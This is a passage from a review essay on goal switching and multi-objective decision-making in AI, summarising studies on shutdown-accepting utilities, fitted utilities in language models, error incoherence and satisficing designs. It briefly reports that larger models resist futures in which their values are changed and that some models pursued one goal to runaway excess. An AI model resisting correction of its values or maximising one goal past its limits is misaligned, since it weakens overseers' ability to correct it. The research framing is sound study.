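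Ranking the goals is another way to design a system that accepts shutdown. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) considers a robot that adds the value of its task to the value of following a shutdown instruction. If obedience is worth 100 points, the robot will disobey for a task worth 101. The paper proposes a lexicographic utility, in which no task can outweigh the instruction. The utility must also be state-dependent, changing with what the person says, so that the robot doesn't shut down when the person wants it to stay on.

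### Utility functions fitted to language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for utility functions in 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly asked each model which of two outcomes it preferred, swapping the order of the options in case the model tended to pick the first.

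They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and adjusted these numbers to fit the model's choices. The predicted probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

This formula fitted larger models better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random choice. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

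These results count against the idea that language models have no consistent preferences, but the goal-switching firm might also pass the test. If someone asked it to rank the bundles while it held neither, it might always put A first. The firm could still pay to exchange A for B once it held A and smoothness was below its target. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question separately, so the models had no holdings or unmet targets that could change their answers.

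Larger models were also less willing to accept futures in which their strong preferences had reversed. This finding concerns models' attitudes to lasting changes in their values, so it doesn't show whether a model's priorities shift while it works on a task.

### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested consistency by giving models the same task many times. They divided each model's error into two parts:

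error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

The models included Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. They fixed software and answered questions about science, general knowledge and safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. This held even when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question.

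Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learned the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

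A high error-incoherence score doesn't necessarily mean that a system is behaving at random. Suppose its target for service is 10, and half its runs end with A, where service is 12, and half with B, where service is 8. The average is 10, so the bias is 0 and the variance is 4. Error-incoherence is then 1, the highest possible score, even if a fixed switching rule determined every result.

In one experiment, Hägele and colleagues combined several attempts into a single system. They collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If squared bias is 1 and variance is 4, averaging four attempts lowers the variance to 1 and error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. But the attempts all had the same goal, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the parts have different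 goals. Averaging is also impractical when a system has to act and can't undo its actions.

### Language models with several targets

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) reports the closest test of goal switching, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini controlled simple simulations. Each model did 10 runs of 100 steps in every simulation and saw its past actions and a separate reward for each goal.

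In one simulation, a model had to keep a level within 10 points of a target while random changes pushed it up or down. The model could add to the level but not reduce it. With one level, both models tested mostly succeeded. With two independent levels, they often did well for dozens of steps and then kept adding to one of the levels. In one run, GPT-4o mini finished with the first level 3 points above its target and the second nearly 11,000 points above.

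A goal-switching agent would have stopped adding to the second level once it reached the target. Another run, by Claude 3.5 Haiku, looks more like goal switching. In the steps that Pihlakas and Kuriakose published, the model added to a level only when that level was below its target. It topped up the second level several times before turning to the first. Pihlakas and Kuriakose still list this as a failure, because the model added either 0 or 7 however large the shortfall was.

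Adding to one level didn't lower the other, so this simulation can't show what the models would sacrifice. Another simulation did involve a trade-off, because the models could divide at most 10 units per step between two running totals, which started at 110 and 120. The reward for each unit shrank as its total grew, and the models were penalized for imbalance between the totals.

In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the first total from step 11 on, and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. Its last 10 units earned a reward of about 0.9, but would have earned about 6.3 in the other total. The penalty for imbalance had reached 460 per step. Telling the models to balance the goals improved their performance but didn't eliminate the failures.

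Pihlakas and Kuriakose think these failures resemble runaway maximisation more than confusion. They and Hägele and colleagues could both be right, because a model that fixes on one goal within each run is still inconsistent if that goal changes from run to run.

Both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than current ones. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also didn't report how often each failure occurred. They suggest that the models may have copied their own earlier actions, which would explain why a model keeps adding to a goal that has already been met.

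### Designs that aim for enough

Other researchers build aspiration levels into the system. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) examines a learner with one goal and several actions to choose from. For each action, the learner multiplies the action's share of past trials by its average reward minus the aspiration level, then chooses the action with the highest result.

Suppose a learner chooses the action with the highest score, which is the action's share of past trials multiplied by its average reward minus the aspiration level. One action has an average reward of 0.6 and accounts for 80% of trials, and another has an average of 0.5 and accounts for 20%. With an aspiration level of 0.55, the first action scores 0.04 and the second −0.01, so the learner stays with the first. With a level of 0.7, the scores are −0.08 and −0.04, so it tries the second. Once the second action's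 share passes a third, the learner returns to the first, and it never settles on either. An observer might mistake this for switching between goals, but the learner has only one goal and its aspiration level is too high.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), by Jobst Heitzig and colleagues, presents an algorithm for an agent with several goals. The agent tries to bring its expected results into an acceptable range rather than maximize any of them. Before each action, the algorithm adjusts the range to what that action can achieve. With a single goal, if the acceptable range is 4 to 6 but an action can deliver only 0 to 5, the range for that action shifts down to 3 to 5. If the action's own range is too narrow, the algorithm shrinks the acceptable range to fit.

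The aspiration levels apply to averages, so an agent that needed 10 on both service and smoothness could toss a coin between A and B. Either option falls short on one goal, but the expected level of each goal is 10. If the coin lands on A, the agent can then aim for the levels that A provides, so the shortfall in smoothness gives it no reason to switch to B. It considers both goals together throughout instead of switching to whichever one is unmet.

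*Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models* (November 2026) presents a design closer to goal switching. It turns Selten's grid of aspiration levels into a decision procedure for AI. When no goal can rise further, the system keeps its present levels and breaks ties between acceptable options by order of urgency, or chooses a cautious standby option if it is very uncertain. Each goal also has a survival floor, backed by a veto. This floor can prevent a disaster, but exchange cycles can still occur if it is below the aspiration level.

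None of these studies tests goal switching in a system made of parts. A direct test could give two language models one goal each, connect them in each of the three ways shown in the earlier table, and make them the same paid offers proposed for the human test. If control always passes to the model with the unmet goal, the system should pay to swap in both directions, unless the models remember the earlier swap and refuse to repeat it. Letting the models negotiate beforehand would also test whether they make the kind of contract Wentworth and Lorell predict.
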